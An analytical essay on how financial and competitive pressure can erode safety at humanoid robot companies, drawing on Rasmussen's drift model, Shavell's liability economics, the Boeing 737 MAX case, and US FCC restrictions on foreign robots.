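A start-up depends on investment until it has enough sales. A hypothetical company with $80 million left that spends $10 million a month will run out of money in eight months. It plans to show its robot to investors in six months and expects the deal to take two more. Replacing an unreliable sensor for detecting people would delay the demonstration by two months, so the money would run out before the new investment arrived. Engineers who want the sensor replaced are in effect asking the company to risk bankruptcy for a change that the investors would not notice.

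Investors could give a company a reason to care about the sensor by asking to see what the robot does when a dummy rolls into its path. A written safety plan is a weaker check, because a company can cut it after investors have seen it, as Gruendel alleges Figure did.

Videos create a similar problem. A robot that slows down whenever someone approaches is dull to watch, and one behind a fence looks unfinished. Fast movement close to people attracts more attention, but a risk assessment would restrict it. A Figure clip of under 20 seconds shows humanoids leaving the factory among passers-by. According to *Новые человекоподобные роботы Figure 03 впервые самостоятельно покинули свой завод-изготовитель*, Figure did not explain whether the robots were autonomous or remotely supervised. Staff with stop controls may have been out of shot, but a competitor can't tell and may film the same scene without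 them.

Agility Robotics argues that when robots bump into or strike people in demonstrations, it can only mean that their makers have not prioritised safety. Agility competes with those makers, and an operator's mistake can also cause a collision, though good safety design limits the harm such a mistake can do. A company can protect its staff by treating every film shoot as a test, with its own risk estimate and a safety lead who can stop it.

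### Costs that show and benefits that don't

Safety spending appears in the accounts, but an injury that never happened does not. Take an extra sensor that costs $2,000 per robot and, across a fleet of 1,000, prevents one serious injury every five years on average (all invented numbers). A manager who removes it saves $2 million. The chance of getting through the following year without such an injury is:

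e^(−1/5) ≈ 0.82

About four times out of five, the sensor will seem unnecessary based on the first year's results. The manager may have moved to another job before anybody is hurt.

A company that records near misses detects the loss of safety sooner than one that has to wait for a serious injury. If there were 50 near misses for every serious injury, removing the sensor would cause about ten more near misses a year, and the first would probably come within a couple of months.

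### Production that outgrows testing

Figure says it went from building one Figure 03 robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Its production line has demonstrated the hourly rate, but has not necessarily sustained it for months. Just over 80% of the robots passed the end-of-line checks the first time. At 24 robots a day, nearly five would need more work before they could leave.

Those checks can find a badly fitted motor, but they may all miss a design fault, which is present in every robot. The example roadmap for the warehouse robot required 30,000 hours without a fall, which would take ten robots nine months. In that time, a factory making one robot an hour around the clock would build about 6,600 more, and any design fault the test revealed would be in all of them.

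Growth doesn't have to weaken safety. Faster production can speed up testing, since 100 robots would complete the same hours in under a month. Figure reports that its larger fleet exposed failures it couldn't see at a smaller scale, and that it now has better diagnostics and a process for recalls. *BotQ*, Figure's account of its factory, adds that redesigning the robot for mass production led the company to create a safety team and a reliability team.

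The number of people who can investigate problems is harder to increase. Suppose each robot has one event a month that takes three hours to investigate. Ten robots need 30 hours of work a month, and 1,000 need 3,000 hours, or about 20 full-time investigators. If the company still has two, they will have to leave nine-tenths of the events uninvestigated. Figure's first production line can make up to 12,000 robots a year, and the company aims to build 100,000 over four years, an average of 25,000 a year. A company with such plans could commit in advance to slowing the line whenever the number of uninvestigated events passes a limit.

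### Rivalry between companies and between states

A company might spend another six months on testing if its competitors did the same, but it can't count on that, and an agreement to wait could raise problems under competition law. American makers are also far behind Chinese ones in shipments. Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, while Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in AP's *FCC Bans Foreign-Made Humanoid Robots, Targeting China Over National Security* (2026).

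A sense of mission can add to the urgency. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Some employees blamed a lax safety culture and Musk's belief that the company was on an urgent quest to create a refuge in space. SpaceX has defended its safety record. Politicians who describe robotics as a national race could create similar urgency.

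On 28 July 2026 the American communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, a list of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before a company can import or sell them in the United States, and new models on the list can't get it. Many headlines described a ban on Chinese humanoids, but the measure is broader in some ways and narrower in others:

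- **New models only.** Companies can keep importing and selling models that already have authorisation, and owners can keep using theirs, as a fact sheet from the FCC (2026) explains. The agency could still revoke existing authorisations, according to Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026).
- **Place of production.** The maker's nationality makes no difference. Robots made in Japan, South Korea and Germany also fall under the measure, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026).
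- **Type of robot.** The definition takes in almost any wirelessly connected robot over 2 kg that moves along the ground, even a vacuum cleaner, as The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* reports. Fixed arms, road vehicles and medical robots are exempt.
- **Government use.** The measure does not affect federal purchases. A defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July would separately restrict the Pentagon's purchases of humanoids, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).
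- **Exemptions.** The Department of War can clear a model or a whole class of robots. At least seven companies had exemptions by late October, as Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) shows.

The official grounds for the measure are supply chains and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters for physical safety because a hacker could make a robot hit someone, but the measure does not address falls or contact force.

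The US restriction on new Chinese models could ease commercial pressure or add to it. A Morningstar analyst told AP that it protects American developers from potential price competition. That might leave them more money for testing, or they might rush to supply the customers that Chinese companies can no longer reach with new models. The restriction also applies to safer designs. If Unitree designed a humanoid that was better at detecting people, it would need an exemption to sell it in the United States, while any older model with authorisation could stay on sale.

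### How work drifts towards an accident

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), written after decades of research on industrial accidents, describes how pressures like these add up. Instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people have some freedom in how they do it. Their choices have three limits, beyond which the company fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, or people lose control of the process and somebody may get hurt.

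Managers demand efficiency to avoid financial failure, and workers save effort to avoid overload. Both tend to move the work towards the safety limit. Everyday variation contributes too, because people regularly try slightly different ways of working and keep the ones that are cheaper or easier.

Backup protections can hide the drift. When someone disables one of several protections, nothing visible happens, because the others still work. Imagine a laboratory where everybody has to stay 3 metres from a moving humanoid:

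- In January an engineer starts stepping over the line to move boxes, because restarting the robot takes five minutes.
- In February the colleague who holds the stop button moves to another project.
- In March the software team raises the arm speed for a demonstration.
- In April a technician skips the weekly test of the emergency stop to save an hour.

Each of them assumes the other protections are still in place. By May, a small stumble could injure someone, and an investigator could easily blame whoever was standing inside the line.

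Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium, which killed 193 people. Separate departments had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and berths, each trying to save time or money. None could easily see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen argued that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, another would very likely have caused an accident later.

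Widening the safety margin often fails because people adapt and use it up. Engineers may ignore a 6-metre line they consider absurd, so a 3-metre line that everybody understands may protect them better. Safety campaigns counter the drift towards unsafe practice only while they continue. Rasmussen preferred to make the limit visible and let people practise working near it. In the laboratory, the robot could sound a tone whenever someone came within falling distance, and the team could review the number of breaches each week. Engineers could also practise stopping a robot that hangs from a safety harness.

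Rasmussen's account explains the direction of drift but gives no way to calculate its speed, so a company can't use it to estimate how close it is to an accident. In his account, people respond to local pressures and nobody weighs up the whole risk, but a company that does weigh it up may still ship too early.

### Why a company may gain by shipping too early

A company can't pay out more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this weakens its reasons to prevent very large harms. Someone with $30,000 has as much to lose from a $100,000 judgment as from a $30,000 one. A company can therefore take on an activity that is too risky, or spend too little on making it safe.

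In this example, which uses invented numbers, a humanoid maker must choose between finishing its safety tests and shipping now. Waiting six months to finish the tests would cost it $200 million. Shipping now would add four percentage points to the chance of a disaster that does $10 billion of harm.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | | $200 million |
| Society's extra expected loss from shipping now | 4% × $10 billion | $400 million |
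| Extra expected loss for a company worth $1 billion | 4% × $1 billion | $40 million |

Waiting is better for society by $200 million, but shipping now is better for the company by $160 million, so the company ships even though it has estimated the risk correctly. Waiting would be better for the company only if it were worth more than $5 billion, since 4% of $5 billion is $200 million.

The example depends on the disaster being enormous. American transport officials value a life at roughly $13 million, so $10 billion corresponds to about 750 deaths. One falling robot could not kill that many people, though an intruder who controlled thousands of home robots might do very serious harm. A company worth $1 billion could pay for most single injuries, so the problem would not arise in those cases. A start-up with $3 million in the bank might be unable to pay for even one injury.

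A high valuation gives a company less incentive to be careful than it seems to. Figure's investors valued it at $39 billion, so its owners have a lot to lose on paper. But much of that value depends on future sales, and it could vanish after a disaster without any of it going to the victims. A long delay might also reduce it.

The legal rule also affects how much care companies take. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care, so Shavell finds that some companies too poor to pay for a disaster will still take proper care to avoid liability altogether. Suppose that waiting counts as proper care and cuts the chance of disaster from 5% to 1%. Waiting would then save the company $40 million under strict liability and $50 million under negligence, both far less than the $200 million it would cost.

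### What happened at Boeing

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of commercial pressure affecting a manufacturer's safety decisions. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. In September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published the most detailed inquiry into Boeing's decisions.

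Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would lose $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed that training. This gave Boeing a financial reason to treat MCAS as a minor addition. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the regulator and kept assuming that pilots would respond within about four seconds. It later gave MCAS more power over the tail.

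The regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged Boeing to pause production because exhausted workers were struggling to meet a rising production schedule, but Boeing kept the line running. Official investigators attributed the crashes mainly to the design and to assumptions about pilots, so Pierson's warning is better evidence of pressure than of what caused the crashes.

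Other inquiries were less critical of the system. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegated certification was effective overall, and Indonesian investigators found that maintenance and the crew's actions contributed to the first crash.

Humanoid start-ups could repeat several of Boeing's mistakes. Their sales contracts could penalise a safety measure, as Boeing's contract with Southwest did. A team could fail to pass on a worrying test result, and engineers could make a function more powerful without properly reassessing its risks. A person detector that depends on one camera would have the same basic weakness as MCAS, which depended on one sensor.

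But Boeing was worth more than $200 billion before the second crash, so limited liability can't explain its decisions. The crashes cost it more than $20 billion, far more than a better design would have. Boeing appears to have misjudged the risk despite its large balance sheet.

A humanoid start-up is more likely to run out of money than Boeing was, and it has less experience and fewer outside checks. Aviation authorities could ground every 737 MAX, and independent investigators could use flight recorders. Humanoid makers have no comparable regulator and usually no independent investigator. However, they can keep a few hundred robots behind barriers while fixing them, whereas an airliner carries passengers from its first commercial flight.

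### What accident inquiries leave out

Inquiries begin with an accident and look back for causes, which can make pressure seem more dangerous than it is. Suppose 900 of 1,000 engineering projects are under heavy pressure to finish, and one project in every hundred has a serious accident, with or without pressure. Investigators would find that nine of the ten accidents happened on projects under pressure, even though pressure had no effect on the accident rate. To measure its effect, they would also need to study the 891 projects that were under pressure and had no accident.

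Few studies compare companies' finances with their safety records. The economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially the smaller ones. This supports the idea that financial strain weakens safety. But American flying continued to get safer after deregulation in 1978 exposed the airlines to much more competition. Strong regulation and independent investigation probably helped, so commercial pressure seems to do more damage where those are missing. There is no comparable study of humanoid makers.

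### The case that safety pays

Agility argues that safety supports commercial success. It expects each safety milestone, from shared aisles to homes, to open a larger market and provide the experience it needs for the next one. It argues that the companies that build this safety foundation, rather than those "moving fastest today", will win those markets.

Agility's experience with demanding buyers supports this argument. The company says it learned a great deal about industrial safety from the rigorous standards at early sites, such as Amazon's in 2023. Digit's field evaluation also let the company give the robot more work at a retailer's site. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Launches Digit 5* that the $300 million in conditional orders for the new robot span several years and come from manufacturing, warehousing and logistics.

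Losing customers' trust can also cost far more than testing. Cruise's fines were trivial compared with the loss of its permits, and Boeing would have saved billions by delaying the 737 MAX. Insurers have a direct interest in preventing claims, and they have improved safety before. UL, whose robot standards are discussed earlier, began in the 1890s by testing electrical equipment for fire insurers.

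Delaying deployment can also harm people. If 1,000 robots would take over lifting jobs in which 3% of workers suffer a serious back injury each year, a six-month delay would mean 15 injuries that the robots could have prevented. Waiting would do more harm than good if the robots would have seriously hurt fewer than 15 people in that time. In the $10 billion example, shipping early would also be right for society if it brought other people more than $200 million in benefits on top of the company's own gain. Early deployment can also help engineers find faults sooner.

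The argument against delaying deployment is strongest for work behind barriers, where robots can already spare people heavy lifting. It is weaker for removing the barriers early, since most of the benefit doesn't require removing them.

Agility's prediction has yet to come true. The company's sales are still small, while Unitree and AgiBot already ship thousands of robots a year. This doesn't refute the prediction, because the markets Agility has in mind have barely opened. But manufacturing and warehousing together accounted for only 18% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, and many other buyers have different priorities. An amusement park that hires a robot for martial arts wants fast kicks near a crowd, and may think a wide cordon would spoil the show. Companies profit from safety when the buyer would suffer from an accident and can tell a safe robot from a dangerous one.

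### What can push back, and when

Several outside checks could change a company's decision, but they draw on different information and take effect at different times.

| Check | Information available | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer contract | The robot at the customer's site, plus any records the contract covers | Before delivery or payment | Spectators and small buyers have little influence |
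| Insurance terms | What the insurer asks for or inspects | When the policy starts, and at renewal | Insurers have few past claims to learn from |
| Liability | Internal documents, if a court orders disclosure | Usually years after an injury | The company may be unable to pay |
| Whistleblower protection | What employees see every day | The warning may come early, but the legal remedy follows retaliation | Managers can ignore the warning |
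| Investor conditions | Plans and test results, if investors ask | Before each payment | Investors may also want speed |
| Regulation | Whatever the law requires companies to submit or report | Before sale, or after an injury | Rules take years to write |

A contract with a large customer can change the decision in the $10 billion example without making the company any richer. If the customer refuses delivery until an outside laboratory has inspected the robot, the company can no longer save $200 million by shipping early. The customer can set this condition without estimating the chance of disaster, but it needs to choose the laboratory and the tests itself, or the company may pick an easy inspection.

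Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can check what the company does. If the law required the company to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be $400 million higher for shipping early, so the company would wait. But if the insurer couldn't tell whether the company had finished its tests, it would charge the same premium either way. The company would then lose even its original $40 million incentive to be careful. Shavell (2005) draws the same distinction between observable and unobservable care in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*.

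An insurer can easily verify that a robot has a second sensor, but not that technicians stay behind a line every afternoon. It could ask for automatic counts of falls and speed-limit breaches, and make cover depend on them. Little public information exists about what insurers currently ask of humanoid makers. A start-up would probably struggle to buy $10 billion of cover at any price, so a legal requirement might keep small companies out of the market. Shavell raises a similar objection to minimum asset rules, which exclude companies that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case.

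Liability comes too late to protect the first victim, but the prospect of it can influence a solvent company from the start. When a company has few assets to lose, courts can sometimes reach its parent company's assets, and Shavell notes that the threat of prison may deter its managers. But it is difficult to prove one manager's guilt when many small decisions created the danger.

Employees are often the first to know about safety problems. Whistleblower law makes it less risky for them to speak up, but it doesn't make anyone act on what they say. According to Claims Journal, Kim's lawsuit against xAI alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that a supervisor disregarded this. Whether or not the allegation is true, employees need a way to reach the board without going through a manager who is under pressure to deliver.

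Investors could release their money in stages and tie each payment to passing a safety gate as well as a working demonstration. If the company in the example would permanently lose $170 million of funding by shipping before it finished the tests, it would no longer gain by shipping early. Investors would have to hold to the condition even when a rival was about to launch. But their liability is limited, so they have less reason than the public to worry about the largest disasters.

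Bystanders who have no contract, such as a child at a robot show, must rely on regulation for protection. The FCC's exemption process shows that the United States can require approval before a new robot goes on sale. Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026) explains that applicants have to describe their ownership and supply chains and submit a plan for moving production to America. No American agency requires a similar approval based on how hard a humanoid can hit someone or how often it falls.
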